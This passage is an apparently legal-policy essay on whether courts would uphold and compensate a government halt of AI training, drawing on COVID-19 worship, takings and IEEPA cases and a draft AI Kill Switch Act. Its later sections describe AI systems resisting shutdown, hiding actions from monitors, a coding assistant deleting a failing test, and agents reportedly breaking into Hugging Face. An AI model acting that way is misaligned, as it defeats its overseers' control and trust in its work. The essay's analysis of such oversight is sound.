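Nevada's rules were harder to defend. A church could admit only 50 people whatever its size, while casinos, gyms and bowling alleys could fill half their capacity, which in the largest Las Vegas casinos meant thousands of gamblers. In July the Court again refused to intervene, by five votes to four. It gave no reason. In *Justice Kavanaugh's Calvary Chapel Dissent Misstates Free Exercise Law*, Dorf (2020) infers that the majority thought the case was similar enough to California's.

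Justice Alito's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak* argued that judges should defer less to officials as an emergency continues. At the start, officials lack time, information and staff, so judges may have to tolerate "very blunt rules". As evidence arrives, judges should expect policies that take more care with constitutional rights. Nevada had been in a state of emergency for four months, and Alito no longer accepted urgency as an excuse.

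Justice Ginsburg died in September 2020, and Justice Barrett took her seat in October. On November 25, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020) to block New York's limits on attendance at worship. New York allowed 10 people at a service in its "red" zones and 25 in its "orange" ones, but set no cap for businesses it called essential, including acupuncturists and campgrounds. Because the rules singled out worship for harsher treatment, the majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. The majority accepted that fighting the virus was a compelling interest but found that the limits were not narrowly tailored, because they were tighter than any the Court had seen before, the plaintiffs had had no outbreaks, and some of the churches could seat more than 1,000.

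Justice Gorsuch wrote that Roberts's reasons for deference in May had "expired" because they depended on the disease being new. He also argued that *Jacobson* had never created a special rule for emergencies. In his view, Harlan had applied the ordinary, lenient test for the kind of right Jacobson claimed, and a ban on worship called for the ordinary strict test. Roberts replied that he had cited *Jacobson* in only one sentence. He wrote that New York's caps seemed "unduly restrictive", but he dissented because the governor had eased them for these plaintiffs while the case was pending.

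Two other dissents defended the limits more directly. Justice Breyer pointed out that new infections across the country were higher than ever and elected officials could respond to changes faster than judges. Justice Sotomayor thought the majority was wrong to compare worship services to shopping at a liquor store, where people do not sing together for an hour. She saw theaters and concert halls as the better comparison, and New York had closed those completely. Her argument about infection risk was convincing, and the majority barely answered it.

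Roberts changed sides in February 2021, when California was forbidding all indoor worship in most of the state. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2021), he wrote that deference, "though broad, has its limits," and that allowing no one in even the largest cathedral did not reflect expertise. The Court blocked the ban by six votes to three but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Justice Kagan's dissent argued that California treated worship the same as theaters and political meetings, and allowed all of them outdoors.

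The last major case, *Tandon v. Newsom*, came in April 2021. California allowed people from no more than three households to gather in a home, for religious or secular purposes. Five Justices blocked the rule for prayer meetings. They held that strict scrutiny applies whenever the government treats *any* comparable secular activity better than religious exercise, and that activities are comparable if they pose similar risks. Since shops and hair salons could bring more households together, California had to show that they were safer than prayer meetings at home. Kagan replied that the state treated secular gatherings at home the same way, and that a home is not comparable to a hardware store.

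Gorsuch went further in a May 2023 statement in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, a case about a COVID-19 order that let border officials expel migrants. He wrote that the country might have experienced "the greatest intrusions on civil liberties" in its peacetime history. He also criticized his own Court for helping several states prolong the order to address a different problem, immigration. No other Justice joined the statement, and it has no legal force, but his second complaint is still a useful warning. If an agency halted a model because it might help make biological weapons, it should not extend the halt over worries about unemployment.

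### Time, a new Justice or the kind of right

The votes help to separate the possible causes.

| Case | Limit on worship | Voted to block it | Voted to leave it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Bay*, May 2020 | 25% of capacity or 100 people | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| *Calvary Chapel*, July 2020 | 50 people | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |
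| *Roman Catholic Diocese*, November 2020 | 10 or 25 people | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Roberts, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| *South Bay*, February 2021 | No indoor services | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Roberts | Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| *Tandon*, April 2021 | Three households in a home | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Roberts, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |

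The length of the emergency explains few of these votes. Four Justices were ready to block California's cap in May 2020, when the pandemic was three months old, and three supported the states throughout. Only Roberts voted both ways. He voted against the state in the case with the harshest limit and sided with the state again two months later, so the severity of the rule explains his votes better than the passage of time does.

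Barrett's replacement of Ginsburg explains more. Had Ginsburg still been on the Court and voted as before, New York would have won 5–4 in November, and California would have won *Tandon* by the same margin. But California would have lost in February 2021 even without Barrett, because Roberts voted against it. A new Justice also cannot explain the eviction moratorium rulings, where the majority shifted between June and August 2021 with the same nine Justices.

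The kind of right at stake matters most for an AI company. Even Kavanaugh, who voted for the churches every time, wrote in *Calvary Chapel* that judges should be "extremely deferential" when a secular business brings a due process claim that it was treated worse than another secular business. A company under a halt order is much more like the Pennsylvania golf course than the Brooklyn diocese.

The company would therefore look for a stronger right to claim, most obviously free speech. Kavanaugh listed content-based suppression of speech among the "red lines" that a state may not cross even in a crisis. The DeVito campaign lost its speech claim because Wolf's order closed offices regardless of their message and left other ways to communicate. An agency could defend an order to stop a training run on the same grounds if it acted because of what the model can do rather than the opinions it expresses.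 An order against publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend because it stops the company from giving information to the public.

### Counting the rulings

A few Supreme Court cases cannot show how often governments lost. In a broader 2024 study in *Health Affairs*, Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet examined federal and state decisions from March 2020 to March 2023. According to the journal, they found that courts deferred to religion and strongly resisted agency discretion, and that vaccination law had become less certain. *New Study Confirms Public Health Policy and Tools Were Weakened* (2024) quotes their conclusion that there is "profound instability" in how judges treat these challenges.

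Plaintiffs won all 112 decisions in the sample, according to Community Commons' *Judicial Decisions Constraining Public Health Powers During COVID-19*, so it is useful for studying why governments lost. Because it leaves out the cases governments won, it cannot show how often they lost, or whether they lost more often as the pandemic went on. Mello called plaintiff victories "relatively unusual" in Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*.

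*Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (2024) uses a larger collection of more than 1,200 decisions, gathered by a partnership of public health law organizations, and also finds shifts in how judges review health orders. Dividing 112 by 1,200, which gives about 9%, is not a reliable way to estimate how often governments lost, because two teams built the collections for different purposes and may not have covered the same cases. A proper test would compare the government's success rate from quarter to quarter across every ruling on one type of order, such as business closures. It would also have to account for changes in the rules and for challengers learning which arguments worked.

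### Keeping a long halt defensible

Even if an emergency's length affects rulings less than it seems to, several Justices have now written that courts' deference eventually ends, and challengers will quote them. The precautions are also a small burden compared with losing the case.

The agency should make new findings whenever it renews the order. A statute's time limit forces someone to decide whether to renew, but they could reissue the old decision with a new date. Gorsuch complained in February 2021 that officials kept "moving the goalposts", with new benchmarks that always put normal life just out of reach. To avoid this, the first halt order should state which test results would end it. If the agency later changes those conditions, it should explain what it has learned.

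The order should also get narrower as the evidence improves. If the first order stops a training run and tests then show that the danger comes from the model's skill in virology, the next order might let the developer resume training on other subjects while inspectors check the training data. Narrowing works best when it follows a schedule. New York eased its limits just before the Supreme Court ruled, but the majority decided the case anyway because the governor had changed the zones eight times in about five weeks and could do it again.

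Equal treatment is harder to judge, because people disagree about what is comparable. An agency should compare projects by their danger before a company's lawyers do. If it halts one developer while a rival or a military contractor trains an equally capable model, it needs a reason it can state publicly. Unequal treatment alone would not entitle an AI company to strict scrutiny. But unexplained favoritism can make an agency's action arbitrary under the APA, and it suggests that the agency does not believe its own warnings. Alito made the second point about Nevada, arguing that the state could not credibly treat small church services as too dangerous while it let crowds gather in casinos.

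A published record supports each of these steps. California's ban on singing survived in February 2021 partly because Roberts saw nothing in the record to contradict the state's evidence that singing spread the virus. Barrett and Kavanaugh also voted to leave the ban in place, because the church challenging it had not shown that the state exempted anyone else. A full AI test report might teach readers how to make a weapon, so an agency could publish its methods and conclusions and give the details only to the judge and the company's cleared experts.

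A renewal clause could require most of this:

> The Secretary may not keep an order in force for more than 30 days, or for more than 60 days after the latest findings, without publishing new findings that:
> (1) tests completed since the order or the latest findings show that the danger named in the order continues;
> (2) no less restrictive order would prevent that harm; and
> (3) projects posing a similar danger are under similar orders, or there is a good reason they are not.

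The clause limits how long an order can run on old evidence, so if Congress passed a law continuing a halt for six months, the Secretary would still have to make new findings during those months. The clause does not extend the order's maximum length.

### Would the danger become clearer?

By early 2021, the two sides in the worship cases agreed on much about the virus. Even Gorsuch accepted that crowds, close contact, long gatherings and singing could increase the risk. Officials could count infections every day. The two sides still disagreed mostly about which activities were comparable.

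Some AI dangers would become clearer in a similar way. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice usable instructions for making a virus, and repeat the test after the developer adds safeguards. A few months of this work should strengthen or undermine the case for a halt. It is much harder to establish whether a more capable successor would escape its operators' control, because the halt prevents the event that would settle the question. Experts might disagree as much after a year as they did on the first day. Sotomayor noticed a similar problem in New York, where the churches were free of the caps partly because the state's measures had worked. An AI company would likewise point to a year without a disaster, and the government could not prove that the halt was the reason.

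How judges would treat such a lasting dispute depends on why they deferred. Roberts gave two reasons in May 2020: the science was uncertain, and officials had to act while the facts were changing. Deference based on uncertainty should last as long as the uncertainty does, but deference based on the need to act quickly ends once officials have had time to study the problem, even if they have not solved it. Alito and Gorsuch both cited the months that had passed as a reason to defer less. Their view probably has more support on the present Court, although the Justices have applied it mainly in religion cases, where the government already had a heavy burden.

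*Jacobson* gives the government a better answer because Harlan let the legislature choose between competing expert theories. But he could cite decades of experience with vaccination and broad medical agreement, and neither exists for AI. He also deferred to a legislature, not to an official acting alone. Congress should therefore decide in the statute what happens if the experts remain divided. Under the clause above, the halt ends unless new tests show that the danger continues, so inconclusive results would end it. Congress could instead allow one more 60-day period when qualified testers disagree. The developer could still call that choice unwise, but it would have to persuade a judge to overrule Congress and not just the Secretary.

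## Preparing for compensation claims from halted businesses

Even when a halt order is lawful, the government may have to pay the company it stops. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and the same rule binds the states. After the COVID-19 closures, gyms, bowling alleys and tanning salons sued for compensation, and nearly all lost. Landlords have done better with their claim over the CDC's eviction moratorium, even though the CDC had no power to impose it.

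### When the government must pay

A taking is clearest when the government physically seizes or occupies property, or lets someone else do so. It must then pay, even if it has good reasons and the occupation is short. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking because it took away the growers' right to keep people out.

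Most restrictions only limit what owners may do with their property. The plaintiff in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building a house on either. The Court held that a restriction is normally a taking if it leaves land with no economically beneficial use. An owner who loses 95% of the land's value does not meet this test.

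Owners with smaller losses have to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which tells judges to weigh three factors:

1. the economic impact on the owner;
2. how far the restriction upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested;
3. the character of the government's action, such as whether it occupies property or only restricts its use for the public good.

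The Court never fixed how much each factor counts, so results are hard to predict.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied these tests to a temporary ban. An agency had stopped nearly all building on land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Court held that judges must consider the property over its whole life, and that land recovers its value when a ban ends. Courts therefore usually apply the *Penn Central* factors to temporary bans. The government may still owe compensation for a ban of 32 months or less, and since 1987 the Court has held that it can owe money for a taking that is already over.

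### Why the closure claims failed

The city of Columbus, Mississippi, closed tanning salons for seven weeks in spring 2020. One salon's owner told officials that the business could operate without personal contact and with no more than two people inside. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon, Incorporated v. City of Columbus, Mississippi* (2022), Judge Edith Jones called such shutdowns "debatable" but ruled for the city because the closure had not let anyone onto the salon's property and nothing showed that it had made the property worthless. The Fifth Circuit refused to consider the *Penn Central* test, which gave the salon its best chance, because the salon had not argued it in the trial court. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a closed business could win under that test.

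A Michigan gym did get a ruling on its *Penn Central* claim. Governor Whitmer had closed gyms for about six months, and in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v State of Michigan*, Judge Jane Markey (2022) wrote for a unanimous state appeals court that rejected the claim. She knew of no federal court or state appellate court that had accepted a takings claim over a COVID-19 business closure, and she listed seventeen rulings against such claims, including *DeVito v. Wolf*. In August 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court let her ruling and a similar one stand in a pair of 5–2 orders, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Court* (2024). WKAR's *Mich. Supreme Court sides with state in COVID-19 shutdown cases* (2024) reports that Justices Viviano and Bernstein dissented.

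These rulings rest on several grounds, and some would help a government defend an AI halt more than others.

**The loss was temporary.** Markey noted that the gym's six-month closure was much shorter than the 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe, and that any lost value probably returned when the gym reopened. This argument is weaker for AI because a half-trained model might be obsolete after 32 months, while a vacant lot would be as good as before.

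**The property still had uses.** The gym's staff could enter the building, and the gym could sell products or online classes. An AI developer could likewise use its computers to run existing models. Courts disagree about how little remaining use is enough. The Fifth Circuit has refused to count the chance of selling restricted land to a speculator as a use, according to the law blog Inverse Condemnation's *A brighter tomorrow is only a day away*.

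**The closure protected the public.** *Lucas* exempts some restrictions on dangerous property and mentions older rulings that owners get nothing when officials destroy property to stop a fire or another grave threat to life. Markey thought this strongly favored Michigan. But the gym had conceded that the closure was a proper use of the state's power, and an AI company probably wouldn't. A trial judge had earlier let the gym's case continue because the state offered no evidence for keeping gyms closed after casinos reopened. An agency would need its test results to fight a compensation claim as well as to defend the order.

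**The state was immune.** Michigan bowling alleys and skating rinks sued in federal court, where the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from private claims for money. Judge Clay (2022), in *Skatemore, Inc., et al. v. Whitmer, et al*, dismissed their case on that ground because Michigan's own courts remained open to them. The owners argued that Governor Whitmer had lost this protection by acting without legal authority after April 30. Clay answered that she had relied on laws then in force, and that a claim that an official exceeded her authority can support an injunction but not a payment from the state treasury.

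Immunity would not protect the federal government, because the Tucker Act lets owners bring takings claims against it in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Cities and counties do not have this immunity, so Columbus had to defend its closure on other grounds.

Walton County, Florida, closed all its beaches early in the pandemic, including privately owned ones. In November 2025, in *Lionel Alford v. Walton County*, Judge Barbara Lagoa (2025) of the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the beachfront owners. *Keep Off the Beach*, by the lawyer John Byrne (2025), summarizes the ruling as finding a physical taking and no "COVID exception" to the duty to pay. The beach closure kept owners off their own land, whereas the gym had lost its customers. An order to stop a training run is more like the gym closure, but an order that shut a company out of its own data center would be more like the beach closure,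 and more likely to cost the government money.

### Can an unlawful order be a taking?

The main exception to the run of failed claims is *Darby Development Company v. United States*. Several landlords sued in the Court of Federal Claims in July 2021, arguing that the CDC had taken their property by forcing them to house tenants who did not pay. The government argued that the moratorium only regulated the relationship between landlords and tenants. It also argued that it was not responsible for any taking because the CDC had acted without authority. A trial judge accepted the second argument and dismissed the case.

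In August 2024 the Federal Circuit revived *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* by two votes to one, with Judge Sharon Prost (2024) writing for the majority. On the landlord-tenant argument, the majority could not see why having to admit union organizers for a few hours infringed an owner's right to exclude people if having to house nonpaying tenants did not. The government cited a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court found that rent control at mobile-home parks was not a physical taking. The majority replied that those rules still let owners evict tenants for not paying.

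Other judges may disagree. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar suit over state and city eviction bans, reasoning that landlord-tenant rules generally aren't physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

The argument about authority has a serious reason behind it, though it looks odd because the government had defended the moratorium as lawful for months and then used its illegality to avoid paying. Only Congress can commit federal money, so an official who exceeds the powers Congress gave should not be able to run up a bill for the Treasury. Judge Timothy Dyk's dissent in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2024) cites more than a century of Supreme Court cases. In one from 1920, an army general had taken land for a military post under a statute that gave this power only to the Secretary of War.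 The owner could recover nothing for the time before the Secretary approved the taking. Dyk thought the proper remedy for an unauthorized order was an injunction, and noted that these landlords had never asked for one.

Prost answered that "authorized" has a special meaning in takings law. An official's act counts as the government's if it falls within the official's normal duties and Congress has not clearly forbidden it. Those duties include carrying out a statute in good faith. The CDC's job was to stop disease from spreading, three Justices had accepted its reading of the statute, and Congress had extended the moratorium for a month. She argued that officials in the older cases had ignored an explicit limit set by Congress. Under the government's theory, officials could occupy someone's property, resist removal in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they had never had a right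 to be there.

Dyk has the stronger case on precedent, because he could find no Supreme Court decision that required the government to pay compensation when an agency had exceeded its statutory authority. Prost has the better argument about fairness, since an injunction that ends a moratorium does not repay a year's lost rent.

In June 2025 the full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Raymond Chen agreed with that decision, but in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025) he called Dyk's reading reasonable and the case an "ideal vehicle" for the Supreme Court to settle the question. The government obtained extra time to seek Supreme Court review and then let the November 3 deadline pass, according to Poist's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025). The case went back to the Court of Federal Claims.

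By September 2026 more than 2,600 landlords had joined the lawsuit. CRE Daily's *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600* reports that they originally sought $26 billion and that their lawyers are negotiating a settlement of roughly $1 billion. The 2024 ruling held only that the landlords had described a taking in their complaint, so they still need a settlement or a judgment. But the Federal Circuit hears appeals in nearly all large takings claims against the United States, and its interpretation of "authorized" would bind the trial court in a case about an AI halt.

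### What clear authorization costs

A statute that clearly authorizes a halt protects the order, but it also prevents the government from arguing that it owes nothing because the official acted without authority. If OSHA banned AI training without such a statute, a developer could probably get the ban lifted but might recover nothing for the lost weeks, because stopping training runs is outside OSHA's normal duties. Under a halt statute, the order would probably stand, but the developer could at least claim compensation.

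The government loses little by giving up this defense for the sake of clarity. Since *Darby*, an agency that acts in good faith within its field can seldom use it anyway, and it helps only when the government's order was illegal.

A drafter might try to keep the defense by adding "This Act does not authorize any order that would require compensation." After *Darby*, that might well protect the Treasury, because Congress would have clearly forbidden the taking. But the developer could then argue that the halt order is a taking and therefore outside the Act, and ask a judge to lift it.

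### A 90-day halt of a $500 million training run

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer is spending $2 million a day on a 250-day training run budgeted at $500 million. On day 150 the Secretary lawfully suspends the run for 90 days because tests show the model could help a novice cause mass casualties. The developer saves its work and uses some of the computers for other jobs.

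| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computers reserved for 90 days at $2 million a day | $180 million |
| Value of other work done on them | −$90 million |
| Saving and restarting the run | $10 million |
| **Direct loss** | **$100 million** |

**Economic impact.** The loss is 20% of the cost of the run, but the government would compare it with the value of the developer's whole business. If the business were worth $50 billion, the loss would be 0.2% of that. The developer might also claim $400 million in profits lost to a rival that released its model first, but compensation usually covers the market value of the property taken and leaves out lost profits. This factor favors the government, though less clearly if the order also barred other work on the computers, because the direct loss would then be $190 million, or 38% of the cost of the run.

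If Congress passed the halt statute before the run began, the developer's **investment-backed expectations** had to allow for the Secretary stopping it. Such notice weakens a claim, though the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it does not automatically defeat one. A developer stopped under an old law that never mentioned AI could more plausibly claim surprise. Passing the statute early may therefore save the government money on compensation as well as time.

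The character of the action counts against a taking, because the Secretary has stopped a dangerous use without taking anything for the government. The developer's best reply would be that the Secretary let rivals continue equally dangerous runs, so it alone bore the cost of protecting the public.

The developer would probably lose. Its chances would improve if repeated extensions kept the run suspended for two years and the model was worthless by the end.

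The Secretary might instead order the developer to hand over a copy of a finished model's weights so that the government can run the model itself. The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal order that made raisin growers give the government part of their crop. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, although the government could have limited raisin sales without committing one. If judges treated an order to hand over weights the same way, they would not apply the three factors, and the government would owe the value of what it took even if it had an excellent safety reason.

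The developer would still have its own copy, which should reduce the payment. The government could also argue that weights are information, more like a trade secret than a crop. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but it considered the owner's expectations instead of applying the automatic rule. Even so, the developer's claim would be much stronger than one over the 90-day halt.

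If the government only needs to test the model, it can avoid most of this risk by sending inspectors to use the developer's own computers. The Court said in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections are generally not takings when they are a condition of a license or permit.

### Whether to include a compensation clause

Congress could leave compensation out of the statute. Developers could still sue under the Tucker Act, but most claims over short halts would fail, so this is probably the cheapest choice. The lawsuits could take years, though. The *Darby* landlords were still negotiating five years after they sued. Leaving compensation out could also make a halt easier to block at the start, because developers without a sure and quick way to get paid could more easily show irreparable harm. In the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court was readier to rule at once partly because it doubted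 that the companies could later recover money for an unlawful seizure.

**A capped scheme.** Congress could instead pay a halted developer's direct costs up to a limit, without requiring proof of a taking. The nearest example is Congress's pandemic rental aid. The *Darby* majority thought that if this money had reached unpaid landlords, they might have had little left to sue over. The landlords complain that the aid was slow to start and left tens of billions of dollars in losses uncovered, according to Multifamily Dive.

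Congress can cap any compensation it offers beyond what the Constitution requires. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed compensation far below market value for property seized in tax foreclosures, a ruling that Somin (2026) strongly criticizes in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*. The ruling gives little support to a cap on AI claims, because a halted developer is not a taxpayer in default.

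Many people would also object to paying a company that built something dangerous. Excluding developers that broke safety rules would partly meet that objection. A separate fund would also ease Dyk's worry that the risk of liability discourages agencies from using legitimate powers, since the money would not come from the agency's own budget.

A dedicated claims court, with judges supported by technical staff, could hear secret evidence and decide quickly. Congress created a special court in the 1970s when it made eight major railroads transfer their property to a new corporation. The Supreme Court upheld that plan in 1974, partly because the owners could still use the Tucker Act to recover any shortfall. But the railroad cases involved huge amounts of property, and there might be only one or two AI halts in a decade, so a new court would have little to do.

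A modest fund backed by the existing court would give most of the same benefits:

> (a) A developer that complies with an order under this Act may recover its documented costs of idle computing and restarting training, up to $75 million per order, unless it violated a safety requirement of this Act.
> (b) If the Constitution requires a larger payment, the developer may claim the difference in the Court of Federal Claims.
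> (c) A claim does not suspend the order, and a payment under (a) is not an admission that the order took property.

Subsection (c) is included partly because the *Darby* majority treated the rental aid as a sign that Congress expected the government to be responsible for any taking. In the hypothetical 90-day halt, the developer would receive $75 million of its $100 million direct loss. It could sue for the other $25 million, but it would have to prove a taking under the *Penn Central* factors and might wait years for a ruling.

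## Testing an improvised AI halt and the bills before Congress

The federal government has already improvised something close to an AI halt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, before a court could rule on whether the export law allowed them.

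The controls kept the models from Americans only as a side effect, since a company able to verify nationality could have kept its American customers. Anthropic also remained free to train its next model. A President who wanted to stop training would need a broader law. The most likely candidate is IEEPA, the emergency statute that courts found did not authorize tariffs.

### A training halt under IEEPA

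Suppose the President declares a national emergency over foreign governments stealing and misusing American AI models, and signs this order:

> For 90 days, no person in the United States may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

IEEPA lets the President "prohibit" the "use" of property, and a training run is a use of computers. The text therefore supports the order better than it supported the tariffs, which depended on a broad reading of "regulate."

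IEEPA requires a threat that comes from abroad. Theft by a foreign intelligence service meets that requirement, but a model that escapes from a data center in Texas does not, even if it goes on to attack computers in Europe. Judges seldom second-guess a declaration of emergency, so the President could probably declare one over theft. But the President may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the declared threat, so a company could ask why the President stopped its training run instead of ordering it to improve its security.

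**The foreign property.** This is where the order would do worst, because IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The result depends on who owns what:

- An American company trains a model on its own computers in Texas. The President has no power over the run. Chips made in Taiwan stop being foreign property once an American company has bought and paid for them.
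- An American company rents computers from a foreign-owned data center. The President could probably forbid this, but the company could move the run to an American data center.
- A foreign company trains its own model on computers in the United States. The President could probably stop this run.

The government might argue that a foreign shareholder gives a company's property the necessary foreign interest. This argument has some support. The Treasury reads "interest" very broadly, and in 2002 a federal appeals court let it freeze an American charity's assets under IEEPA because the money was meant to benefit foreigners. But almost every large listed company has foreign shareholders. If that were enough, the President could use IEEPA to stop an American bakery chain from using its ovens. The Supreme Court rejected the CDC's reading of its powers partly because that reading had no clear limit,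 and it would probably reject this argument too.

The order would therefore fail against the companies that were its main targets, even before a judge reached the major questions doctrine. The President might still gain some time, since the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled.

An order not to publish a model's weights abroad has a closer foreign connection, but IEEPA does not let the President restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 that exception helped TikTok persuade federal judges to block restrictions on its app.

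### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act would replace this kind of improvisation with an express power. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The office published a draft dated July 13, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Lieu introduced the bill ten days later as H.R. 9917. The introduced version, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), has the same cost and revenue thresholds, penalties and exclusion for testing as the draft.

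The bill covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other noncommercial uses are exempt.

Under a literal reading of the revenue test, the bill would not cover the developer of a model released in March until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. The government could argue that "such technology" means the company's whole line of models. But the bill defines covered technology as "an artificial intelligence system" that took a certain amount of computing to develop, which seems to mean a single model.

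The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the draft requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year. The Secretary would consider factors such as costs to small businesses, the capabilities of the technology, and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The draft would not limit how far the thresholds could move, so a Secretary could cut the $100 million threshold to $1 million and drop the revenue test. Letting the Secretary change each number by at most half in a year, and never below a fixed minimum, would remove most of this risk.

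Roll Call reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that would write the rules, would also decide which security incidents the bill covers. The July 13 draft doesn't give the agency that power. Adding it would be a bad idea, because an official who can redefine what triggers her own emergency power faces very few limits.

The choice of agency is better. The cybersecurity agency already protects computer networks and critical infrastructure, so stopping an AI system that is attacking the power grid is close to its usual work. Halting a model that helps someone make a biological virus is further from that work, and the draft has no mission clause to cover it.

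### What triggers an order

The Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
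- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the draft does not require any risk and mentions critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings only as examples. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is pursuing an unintended goal, so it would technically give the Secretary power over the whole system.

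The list is also too narrow, because like any trigger based on incidents it misses dangers that testers find before anything goes wrong. The draft would probably not have let the Secretary act on the weakness that the Amazon researchers found in a safeguard, although Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the June export controls.

### What the Secretary could order

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The draft says this may include halting the model, cutting off all its users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, or shutting the system down.

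None of the four actions listed in the bill would stop a training run. The government could argue that they are only examples, but the CDC lost with that argument when it defended its eviction moratorium. All four actions concern a system already in use, and the bill's stated purpose is to make sure companies can shut such systems down. A developer ordered to stop training its next model would also point out that it does not yet offer that model to anyone, and it would probably win.

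"Proportionate" limits how severe an order may be, much as Justice Kagan read "sufficient" as a maximum in the telephone subsidy case. But it doesn't specify what else the Secretary may order, so it's unclear whether she could make a company hand over its weights or bar it from hiring. A closed list of what she may restrict or require, including training, would be clearer.

The draft also omits an end date, so the Secretary would never have to renew the order or publish new findings. A proportionate order presumably has to end when the incident does, but it is hard to tell when an incident of concealment has ended, because a model that hid an action from its monitors in July might do so again in October.

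Some of the draft's provisions are good. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, so an order can be reversed. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order. The draft also sends challenges to one court, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. This avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that caused two small businesses to lose their injunction in the tariff litigation.

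The draft gives a company little process before it reaches that court. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company then has until the 60th day after the order to go to court. The draft doesn't require the Secretary to disclose evidence or hold a hearing on the shutdown itself. Appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses, so the judges would depend on whatever record the department had hurriedly assembled.

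### Penalties, and a 30-day gap

A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would cost a year's revenue from the system.

The Secretary would impose the penalty after a hearing inside the department. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties this way in fraud cases, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A developer would claim the same right. Under the draft, the Attorney General could instead sue the developer in a district court.

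A subsection on compliance could undo much of this. It excuses any "technical defect that results in a violation" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but the exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If the Secretary orders a company to shut down a dangerous system and the shutdown mechanism fails, the company could argue that it has 30 days to fix the mechanism before it is in violation. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

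TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a different concern, which is whether businesses that rely on a model could keep operating through a shutdown. The draft requires the company to notify its users where practicable. It also directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules. A hospital whose scheduling software runs on the halted model would want the Secretary to consider that disruption before signing an order as well.

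### The Hugging Face breach

Lieu and his cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion a week earlier. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* attributes the intrusion to a combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

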